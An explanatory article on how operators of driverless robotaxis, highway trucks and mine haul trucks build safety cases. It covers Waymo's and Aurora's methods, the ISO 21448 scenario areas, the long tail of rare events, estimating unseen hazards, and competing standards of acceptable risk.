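# Safety cases for deployed autonomous vehicles: how operators justify driverless cars and haul trucks when unusual situations cannot all be foreseen

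## What a safety case is and what it has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail used the method first. Companies that run autonomous cars and trucks have since adopted it to decide whether a vehicle is ready to operate without a driver.

Operators need an argument because no list of tests could be complete. A vehicle on a public road will sooner or later meet something its designers did not think of, as the designers themselves acknowledge. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo set out the company's method. They write that real driving depends on an infinite number of factors, so part of any verdict on safety comes down to expert judgement. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*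 (2026), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues from TU Braunschweig, the truck maker TRATON and other institutions call safety-relevant incidents inevitable once automated vehicles drive in an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. The vehicles are in service anyway, and an operator has to explain in the safety case why that is acceptable.

### Vehicles in service without a driver

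Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the most familiar of these vehicles. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States, but it does not disclose its exact fleet size (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). The best available figure comes from unnamed sources cited by the news outlet Semafor, whose report Stumpf relayed in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Those sources put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and described plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. In September the company was completing more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, 2026).

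Driverless highway trucks are far fewer. Aurora Innovation, a developer in Pittsburgh, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and reported over 100,000 driverless miles six months later, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives a total of more than 250,000 miles by January 2026 and a target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of that year. The company was well short of that target in early December, when it had more than 20 trucks built or in the fleet and planned to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a page on the German investor site AktienCheck.

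The vehicles in mines are haul trucks, very large dump trucks that carry ore and waste rock around a pit. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, Hancock Iron Ore runs 78 haul trucks converted to driverless operation with a system from the equipment maker Epiroc. The two companies report that the trucks have travelled 12.1 million kilometres without drivers and moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*). The Chinese company CiDi has a much larger fleet, with more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China (Nordqvist, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, 2026).

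### The driving task and the levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering body, defines an automated driving system (ADS) in its vocabulary standard J3016 as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings, reacting to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

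Waymo's remote staff can give a car information and direction, but Favarò and colleagues state that the ADS still performs the entire driving task while the staff do this. Under SAE's definitions, this is remote assistance; it would be remote driving if the staff steered and braked the car themselves.

SAE sorts vehicles into levels from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the technology supports a human driver, who must keep watching the road. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) drives, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also performs its own fallback, the response when it can no longer drive normally. It operates only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's cars and Aurora's trucks are Level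 4. SAE's definitions were written for on-road traffic, so they strictly exclude mine trucks, but these too must drive and stop safely with nobody on board.

Removing the driver makes the safety argument much harder to write. Loba and colleagues observe that makers of driver-assistance features could build their case by collecting the documents that industry standards call for. They consider this insufficient for an automated driving system (ADS), where the case must also explain how those documents together show that the system is safe.

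### Claim, argument and evidence

Under UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and it covers only the use and surroundings it names. It consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as that a particular truck is acceptably safe on the road from Dallas to Houston. Evidence is material that a reviewer can inspect, such as test results, hazard analyses or training records. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. Even excellent test reports are not a safety case unless someone has written down what they are supposed to prove.

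Loba and colleagues work through a small branch of such an argument for a truck that drives itself between logistics centres. The truck's ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. Their top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, for example when heavy snow starts mid-journey. For that to be true, the truck has to detect the conditions around it correctly, classify them as outside the ODD, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop called a minimal risk condition.

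The claim that the truck reads conditions correctly is still too broad to test, so Loba and colleagues split it by type of condition. One of the resulting claims, that the truck correctly determines snowfall, is specific enough to test. A developer might run the truck's perception software on recordings from snowy roads and count how often it misses heavy snow. A low miss rate supports the snowfall claim, which in turn supports the claim about reading conditions, and so on up to the top claim. If the miss rate is high, the top claim loses that support however good the truck's brakes are, because the truck would not know that it had to stop. Loba and colleagues also propose monitoring the miss rate in service. If it proves too high, the operator could change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

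Their example also contains a deliberate gap. The general template has claims about detecting an ODD exit but none that detection leads to a manoeuvre, and they add the missing claim only when they fit the template to the truck. The detection software could have passed every test without revealing the omission, so a reviewer has to read the argument to find it.

An operator has to show that a vehicle's residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. The top claim of a safety case is never that the vehicle will not crash. Vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable, in its context, by society's moral norms.

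### Waymo's method

Waymo makes this claim about its whole ride-hailing service, which includes dispatching, rider support, roadside assistance and remote assistance as well as the car. Favarò and colleagues divide the possible sources of harm into three layers. Architectural hazards are part of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors are placed. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from other parts of running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the vehicle or a worker failing to secure cargo. The layers overlap, and a hazard in one layer can be addressed in another. For example, Waymo can deal with a blocked view by changing the sensors or by making the car slow down.

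For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions that represent an acceptable level of risk. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its ADS in conflict scenarios with NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. The criterion is that the ADS performs comparably or better across the groups of scenarios and road users. A pass is meaningful only if two subclaims hold: that the criterion is reasonable, and that the testing gives credible evidence that the ADS meets it. Separating them is useful because a car can easily pass a badly chosen test.

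Favarò and colleagues are also explicit about how little one method covers. They classify criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions:

- how severe the potential harm is
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to it
- whether the test concerns traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the ADS is fully working or degraded
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

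The collision avoidance tests assess how a fully working Waymo car responds to someone else's mistake. They provide an overall comparison, with less confidence for the most severe cases. They do not cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts itself. The complete safety case has to show that other methods together cover what these tests leave out.

The whole approach depends on the first assumption the paper lists, that Waymo can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. The paper does not claim that this list is complete. It uses the word "discovery" for the work of turning unknown hazards into known ones. Before a release, Waymo also assesses whether its staff can monitor the fleet and respond to events in real time, partly to reduce the risk from extremely rare events. The paper treats the decision to release as a prediction. Monitoring afterwards shows whether the prediction was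 right, but high confidence in outcome measures such as collision counts takes years to build.

Waymo writes its arguments in ordinary language in tables, with one column for limitations and another for rejected alternatives. The two columns are a response to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Loba and colleagues describe a related bias, which they link to past aviation accidents. Teams that gather evidence before writing the argument tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have.

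Waymo is somewhat exposed to this objection because it wrote its formal case as a translation of testing methods already in daily use. Favarò and colleagues argue that this keeps the case true to what the company does. As safeguards, a separate team writes the case, the owners of each method check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these safeguards are enough. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* describes a safety case as including the actual results of validation tests. The 2023 paper, presented as a methods paper, explains how Waymo argues for safety but contains no such results for the service.

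### Aurora's framework

The main claim in Aurora's Safety Case Framework, which the company publishes online, is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is *proficient*, or acceptably safe in normal operation; it is *fail-safe*, or acceptably safe when something breaks; the company is *continuously improving*, in that it evaluates and resolves all identified issues that pose an unreasonable risk; the vehicle is *resilient* against foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events; and the enterprise is *trustworthy*. The last claim brings management and safety culture into the argument.

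Some of this wording reflects the limits of what a company can foresee. A company can resolve only the issues it has identified, and the resilience claim covers only "reasonably foreseeable" misuse. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* describes a partial technical answer. The company's software blocks driverless operation outside the ODD, and it also uses triggers to detect unsuitable conditions that no written restriction covers. The truck may then handle the condition alone, or a remote specialist may review it, often while the truck is already moving to a minimal risk condition.

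Aurora builds a separate safety case for each vehicle and use by selecting claims from the framework, which serves as a master list. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 without one. Removing the operator eliminates claims about hiring and training that person but adds claims about everything the truck must then do for itself. A team must produce evidence for each claim, and assessors decide whether the evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can then approve the planned operation, attach conditions to it or postpone it.

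Aurora used this procedure for its driverless launch. Shortly beforehand, it described its driverless safety case for the Dallas–Houston route as "on the verge of closing", or nearly complete. A new truck model then required a new case. Aurora (2025) required a closed safety case before its International LT trucks could haul freight without the in-cab observer a partner had requested. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still listed that step as upcoming, and by July 2026 the company had announced the launch of its second-generation hardware on a new driverless truck (Aurora, 2026). The public can follow these decisions but cannot check them, because Aurora publishes the upper levels of its framework but not the detailed evidence.

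### The argument in seven premises

Waymo divides its safety case by the source of harm, and Aurora by the state of the vehicle and the company, but both cases depend on the same seven premises. Together, these premises support the conclusion that the residual risk is acceptable, even though nobody has listed every situation the vehicle may meet. The argument for a driverless mine truck has the same form.

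1. The operator has fixed a standard of acceptable risk. Without one, no test result could count as good enough. Waymo, for example, checks its software releases against twelve criteria.

2. The operating domain excludes what the system cannot handle. The operator chooses the roads, speeds and weather, or in a mine the zone and who may enter it, so that situations beyond the system's abilities mostly stay outside.

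3. Evidence shows that harm inside the domain is rare enough. The evidence comes from driving, from simulation and from tests on closed tracks, and it has to support a statement about future driving as well as a record of past driving.

4. The system recognises when it cannot cope and reaches a safe state. This premise applies to situations that the designers did not foresee as well as to broken parts. The vehicle does not have to understand what is in front of it, provided that it detects the difficulty and stops somewhere safe.

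5. People can help in time. They include remote assistance staff, roadside crews and, in a mine, control-room operators. Each has to learn of the problem and act while acting still makes a difference.

6. The operator finds new failures and removes them before they do much harm. It watches safety performance indicators, measurements in service that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. When one fails, the operator corrects the software, restricts the domain or stops the fleet.

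7. Someone able to reject the argument has checked it. At Aurora this is the Safety Review Board, and at Waymo reviewers within the company. Some laws also require the developer to submit a safety case to a public authority.

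## Why unusual situations cannot all be listed

News reports tend to call any strange incident with a driverless car an edge case. Engineers use several terms that are more precise, because rarity and danger do not always go together, and some situations that nobody thought of are missing from every list.

### Edge cases, rare events and unknown unknowns

A *rare event* is something that seldom happens, whether or not it causes trouble. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of stop signs he has seen at some naval air stations, where road traffic must give way to crossing jet fighters. A robotaxi that stopped there as it does at any other stop sign would handle this rare event without difficulty.

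A *critical scenario* is one that carries a risk to safety. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander of the University of York note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) that both typical scenarios and edge cases may be critical. For example, a child running out between parked cars creates a critical scenario, and a large fleet will encounter this many times.

An *edge case* is a rare situation that the system may handle badly. For example, a flooded street is an edge case for a car trained only on dry and wet roads. Hodge and colleagues describe edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundaries of the ODD. Koopman prefers to count anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, even if it is common on the road. A person in a heavy parka would be an edge case if the developer had recorded only in summer. Under this definition, a company can't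 excuse a failure by calling the situation rare. The definition also covers Waymo's trouble with school buses, which Tech Brew (2026) considers too common to be an edge case in the usual sense.

The *long tail* is the very large set of rare situations. It includes sand spilled on a dry road, a street closed for a foot race and a dog pulling on a leash too thin to see. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but a fleet that drives all day will regularly encounter one.

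An *unknown unknown* is a situation that developers have not thought of and do not know they are missing, so examples can be given only in hindsight. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Without that test, the developers would have had little reason to list yellow raincoats as a hazard.

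Ordinary things combine in too many ways for even a longer list to cover. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate to each other. If engineers described a street by only 20 features with five possible values each, there would be about 95 trillion combinations (5 to the power of 20). They could not check the features one at a time because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, an obstacle in one place may be hazardous only if other obstacles stand in particular places.

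In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues from TU Braunschweig and several companies trace much of the difficulty to the open context in which the vehicle drives, regardless of how engineers build the system. Using conventional software instead of AI would therefore not remove the difficulty.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers hazards of this kind in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448. The standard applies when a system causes danger even though nothing in it has broken. For example, a camera may work as its maker intended and still fail to show a pedestrian in fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken electronics.

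ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a cyclist in daylight, whom the car passes with enough room | Area 4: a man carrying a mattress across the road, for whom the car would stop although nobody planned for him |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun that engineers know can blind the camera | Area 3: a danger that nobody has thought of |

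Scenarios move between areas as developers learn about them. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center give the example of ice plates on the roof of a truck ahead. The automated car's sensors can only partly observe the truck's load, so the car doesn't increase its distance, and the ice may fall on it. In the standard's vocabulary, the ice is a *triggering condition*, a specific condition that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The scenario is in Area 3 until someone thinks of it. Once someone writes it down, it moves to Area 2, where engineers can test for it. If they make the car keep a longer distance behind trucks in freezing weather, and tests show that this works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

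The standard does not require a complete list of Area 3 scenarios. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), which goes through the standard clause by clause, Clause 11 requires the developer to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The recommended methods include exploring real roads for new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, the developer must monitor the vehicles in the field, partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

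How strictly this binds a developer is open to doubt. Putze and colleagues found that the standard confines its mandatory "shall" statements to short and rather abstract lists of objectives. The clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy allow a developer to judge every risk in words, without numbers. The researchers propose a more rigorous calculation, which puts an upper limit on the probability of a given harm:

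P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition such as falling ice, B is the car's hazardous behaviour, E is the hazardous event that follows and H is the harm. Each term multiplies the chance of the trigger by the chance of every later step, given the steps before it, and the formula adds up these terms for all known combinations. Putze and colleagues state that this assumes harm arises only from combinations someone has identified. Area 3 therefore adds nothing to the total, however large it is, and a developer who uses the formula needs a separate argument about unknown combinations.

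Measures of scenario coverage have the same gap. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends that developers set required coverage levels and statistical confidence bounds for each class of scenario. This is a sound way to organise testing, but coverage is measured only against the classes on the list, so a developer can reach 100% even if the list omits a class that belongs on it.

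### Koopman's two worlds

Whether missing types of situation matter depends on how many there are and how the risk is spread among them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman illustrated this by comparing two imaginary worlds. The comparison is easiest to follow with somewhat smaller numbers than his.

Suppose World A contains 100 types of hazard, each of which a vehicle meets once in 10 million miles on average, and World B contains 100,000 types, each met once in 10 billion miles. The total danger is the same, because a vehicle in either world meets one hazard every 100,000 miles on average. A company drives 10 million test miles and permanently fixes every type it encounters. If a vehicle meets a type once in L miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−m/L). The chance that the company meets and fixes any given type is therefore 1 − e^(−1),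 or 63%, in World A and 1 − e^(−0.001), or 0.1%, in World B.

So the company removes about 63% of the risk in World A, and its vehicles then meet a hazard about every 270,000 miles. In World B the same effort removes only 0.1% of the risk and lengthens the interval from 100,000 miles to about 100,100, even though the company fixes more types of problem there (about 100, compared with 63 in World A).

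Real roads probably lie between the two, so the table also includes a mixed world in which half the risk comes from 50 types of the more frequent kind and half from 50,000 types of the very rare kind.

| Test miles | Risk removed in World A | Risk removed in World B | Risk removed in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 9.5% | 55% |

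Progress in the mixed world is quick at first and then nearly stops once the company has dealt with the frequent types, because the rest turn up too rarely. Another 900 million miles remove only about five percentage points. Koopman's own figures are larger. He assumes a billion test miles, with one unsafe surprise per million miles in both worlds. In his heavy-tailed world, fixing everything found in that billion miles lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make vehicles acceptably safe, and that they also need a way to detect that they are facing a surprise.

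The calculation favors the company in assuming that every fix works and creates no new problem. It also doesn't show whether the real distribution of rare events is heavy-tailed. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, and in his more recent essay he still writes only that the distribution *might* be too heavy-tailed for companies to catch enough rare events.

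### Estimating how much is still missing

An operator can get some idea of which world it is in from how often the same type of hazard recurs in its own records. The total number of hazards doesn't help, because a fleet would log about 100 in 10 million miles in either world.

An operator can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of all events seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out this method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Suppose an operator's log contains 400 unusual events. Most belong to types that recur, such as fallen branches, but 60 are the only one of their type. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a type the operator has never logged is then about 60 divided by 400, or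 15%.

In World A, about 37 of the 100 logged hazards would be the only one of their type, giving an estimate of 37%, which matches the share of risk left after the fixes. In World B, nearly every hazard would be the only one of its type, and the estimate would be 99.9%. The method is accurate enough to tell the two worlds apart. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case squared error at roughly 0.61 divided by the number of events, so the typical error for 100 events is about 8 percentage points.

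The estimate assumes that events are independent samples from one distribution, which in practice means that conditions stay the same. Driving often breaks this assumption. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. An operator that moves from a desert city to a snowy one can't rely on its old log. Independence fails when one cause affects many vehicles at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, by the journalist Junko Yoshida, describes a power outage in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. An operator that logged each car separately would have had hundreds of entries of a single type, and its estimate of what was still missing would have dropped sharply for no good reason.

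The estimate can also reflect wishful thinking, because the operator decides what counts as a type. New types seldom appear if a mattress and a fallen power line both count as "object on the road", but they appear constantly if each is its own type. The estimate also does not reflect severity, so the missing 15% could be mostly harmless or could include the fleet's worst crash.

A type of situation that has come up once or twice may be nearly as troublesome as one that has never come up, since a learned system needs more than a couple of examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good and Turing's idea to estimate the total probability of situations for which the data fall below a chosen minimum. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, says that its risk assessment similarly counts missing evidence against the truck, and that this pushes the company to test scenarios it has explored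 too little. That is the right incentive, but someone at the company still has to notice which scenarios those are.

### Handling a situation without having seen it

Koopman's calculation assumes that each type of hazard needs its own fix. Operators can reasonably reply that a system can handle situations it has not seen before. A learned model applies general patterns from its training data to new cases. Simple rules apply even more widely. A car that slows down and keeps clear of anything in its path can avoid a mattress, a ladder or a runaway shopping trolley without identifying it.

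If the reply is right, testing removes far more of the risk in World B. Suppose that the 100,000 types fall into 100 families of 1,000 related types each, and that one fix works for a whole family. A vehicle meets some member of each family once in 10 million miles on average, so World B behaves like World A and the first 10 million test miles remove 63% of the risk. If each fix works for only half of its family, the same miles remove 32%. The dispute is therefore about how many related types each fix covers.

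People can apply what they have learned to situations very different from any they have met before. Koopman recalls driving towards a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. The gap between them looked clear, but something seemed odd, so he slowed down. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see and would have hit if he had kept going. He had no rule for invisible leashes, but he noticed that something was wrong. Machine learning is weak at this because a model tends to be overconfident in situations unlike its training data.

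Learned models generalise, but unevenly. Koopman points out that even a damp road, halfway between the dry and wet roads in the training data, may cause trouble if the model arbitrarily treats it as fully dry. Nolte and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the mathematical flexibility of neural networks, which lets them learn almost any relation between input and output but also means that a slight change in the input can change the output a lot.

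*When and How Severely* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model, a learned driving model that takes in images and text and produces driving actions. The researchers added noise to the sensor input in six driving scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. But the model's tolerance in one scenario did not reliably predict its tolerance in another, and two disturbances that caused the same average error in the car's path could differ in how often they led to severe failures. Noise is also a mild form of unfamiliarity, since the model could have recognised the street itself.

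Safety arguments for such models also rely on lists of situations. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues build a safety case for SimLingo, a research system of this type that runs in a driving simulator. They describe such systems as more flexible and adaptive, but note that a passenger's spoken or typed instructions create new hazards, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the car. Their analysis covers nine listed situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Such systems may be as flexible as described, but a safety case built this way gives no evidence of that outside the nine situations.

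The rule "slow down and keep clear" has a firmer basis, because a lower speed reduces the harm in most collisions and gives the vehicle more time to respond. It fails when the manoeuvre itself is dangerous. In Putze and colleagues' ice example, a car that swerves to avoid the falling plates may hit a vehicle in the next lane. The rule also doesn't help a car interpret a road worker's stop sign, because the car has to understand what the person is doing. Caution by a whole fleet can cause problems too, as it did in San Francisco when stalled cars blocked traffic across the city. Yoshida writes that the companies do not claim that their cars handle unusual situations better than a human driver would.

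### Generating edge cases automatically

Developers can also try to find rare situations before vehicles meet them on the road, but the older methods are inefficient. Random sampling produces mostly ordinary scenarios, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to create difficult ones, can take millions of training rounds.

Hodge and colleagues generate test scenarios for autonomous systems using language models that run on a laptop. One model reads the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, then writes a scenario with obstacles, waypoints and goals. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can improve it. A simulator then runs and scores the result. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the program creates similar scenarios; otherwise, it tries different ones. Finally, it groups the failures to find shared triggering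 conditions. The researchers report that this method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the baseline methods.

This partly answers an objection that Koopman raised in 2018, that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. A language model can compose a scene that no engineer on the team would have imagined. But it still starts from a written description of the operating domain, and Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that such a description may not capture every scenario. If the description leaves out ice on truck roofs, the model may or may not add it from general knowledge.

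Passing the generated tests is also limited evidence of safety. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply what software testers call the pesticide paradox, in which correcting a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. Generating new scenarios after each correction reduces this problem, but the scenarios come from a language model, so they don't show how often situations occur on the road. Developers therefore can't use them in the Good–Turing formula to estimate how much of the real long tail remains unseen. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some unusual combinations but thinks it probably won't be enough.

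## What counts as safe enough

Testing cannot remove every rare hazard, so an operator has to accept some risk and decide how much. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules, the UK government calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), laws that treat safety as the absence of risk could leave developers unsure of their legal position or even keep the technology off the road.

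Regulators and operators use four standards to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough. They compare its risk with the level society tolerates, the harm human drivers cause, or the cost of reducing that risk, or they compare its driving with a good driver's.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

The definition of safety in vehicle standards sets no numerical limit on risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how car makers apply it. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The evidence is therefore a hazard analysis and tests showing that each safety measure works.

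Many small risks can pass this test and still add up to a large one. If engineers accept 1,000 hazards because each injures someone only once in a billion miles, the hazards together injure someone once in a million miles. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require a maker to work out the total. UL 4600 strongly recommends doing so, but it lets whoever writes the safety case define what "acceptable" means, so a developer could choose a lenient threshold and then prove that it meets that threshold.

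The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also acts against defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Its investigators usually look for a pattern of crashes or incidents. Historically, they have not considered whether the vehicle as a whole is safer than a human driver.

### Positive risk balance

A vehicle has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would on the same roads. If r is the rate of each kind of harm per mile and w is the weight given to its severity, the condition is:

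Σ w × r(automated) < Σ w × r(human)

Companies usually define "safe enough" in terms of deaths alone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage, and comparing the vehicle with human drivers in the same operational design domain rather than with a national average. An operator needs crash records from a very large number of miles to meet this standard, and outsiders need the mileage to check the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that US operators other than Waymo release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

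Whether a driverless vehicle counts as safe enough also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose alert, sober drivers injure one person per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and injure people ten times as often. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 injuries per million miles. A robotaxi that injures 1.3 people per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an alert, sober one.

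### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a safety standard above that of the average driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

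The UK government published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. Under these, vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and interact safely with the emergency services. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The British government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It expects British deployments to remain too small in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates also vary by road type, and collision figures become available only after the vehicles are in service.

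Assessors would look at how the vehicle drives instead. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering benchmarking automated lane keeping against drivers good enough to enter examiner training. A draft UN regulation also refers to a competent and careful human driver.

Some people who responded to the government wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable one and that stricter requirements would delay vehicles it expects to make roads safer.

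Tests based on good human driving can miss mistakes that humans rarely make. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, and the robotaxi drove into it. A driving examiner would have little reason to test for this. Measuring performance against the Act's second aim, safer roads overall, would reveal such failures only once they were common enough to affect the crash figures.

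### Reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable

Workplace safety law in Britain and Australia requires employers, including mine operators, to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An English court explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

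Suppose a barrier at a mine costs $200,000 and removes a 1-in-50 chance of a death over its lifetime. If the mine values preventing a death at $5 million, the barrier is worth $100,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the law might still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not obviously a gross disproportion.

To meet this standard, the mine has to show which further precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Evidence that driverless trucks are safer than trucks with drivers is not enough if a cheap precaution would make them safer still. Under Australian law, the duty also depends on what the employer ought reasonably to know, so ignorance of a well-known hazard is no excuse. But the duty alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous operation could satisfy it if every further precaution were extremely expensive.

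### Average harm and who suffers it

The case for a statistical standard starts with the harm human drivers already do. Crashes involving them kill nearly 40,000 people in the US each year, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Suppose human drivers injure one person per million miles and a robotaxi fleet would injure half as many. If the fleet could replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, each year of delay would result in 50 more injuries. Waymo reports much lower rates of serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, which supports the assumption that a robotaxi fleet can be safer.

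A statistical standard also suits vehicles that will face situations nobody has listed, because an injury counts in the total whether or not the designers foresaw its cause.

Koopman and Widen object that a lower total can hide risk transfer, in which some people become safer and others less safe. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. For example, if human drivers killed 85 vehicle occupants and 15 pedestrians, the new vehicles might kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50, giving a positive risk balance, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the vehicles, would be in more danger.

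Incidents on real roads show signs of uneven risk, although they do not prove that risk has increased for any group. Of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, which could explain part of the cluster.

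Children may be another such group. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin has counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's has counted nine. Waymo says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, saying they perform perhaps ten times worse.

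A good average safety record also does not excuse driving that would be negligent in a human. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that people would still see the risk as unreasonable, because the maker had automated a breach of traffic law, even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and reduced total harm. If such a car hit a pedestrian it had not detected, the maker could face a negligence claim.

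Their remaining objection is to the comparison with human drivers, because public transport is much safer than driving. If robotaxis were only as safe as ordinary cars but attracted passengers from buses and trains, total deaths could rise.

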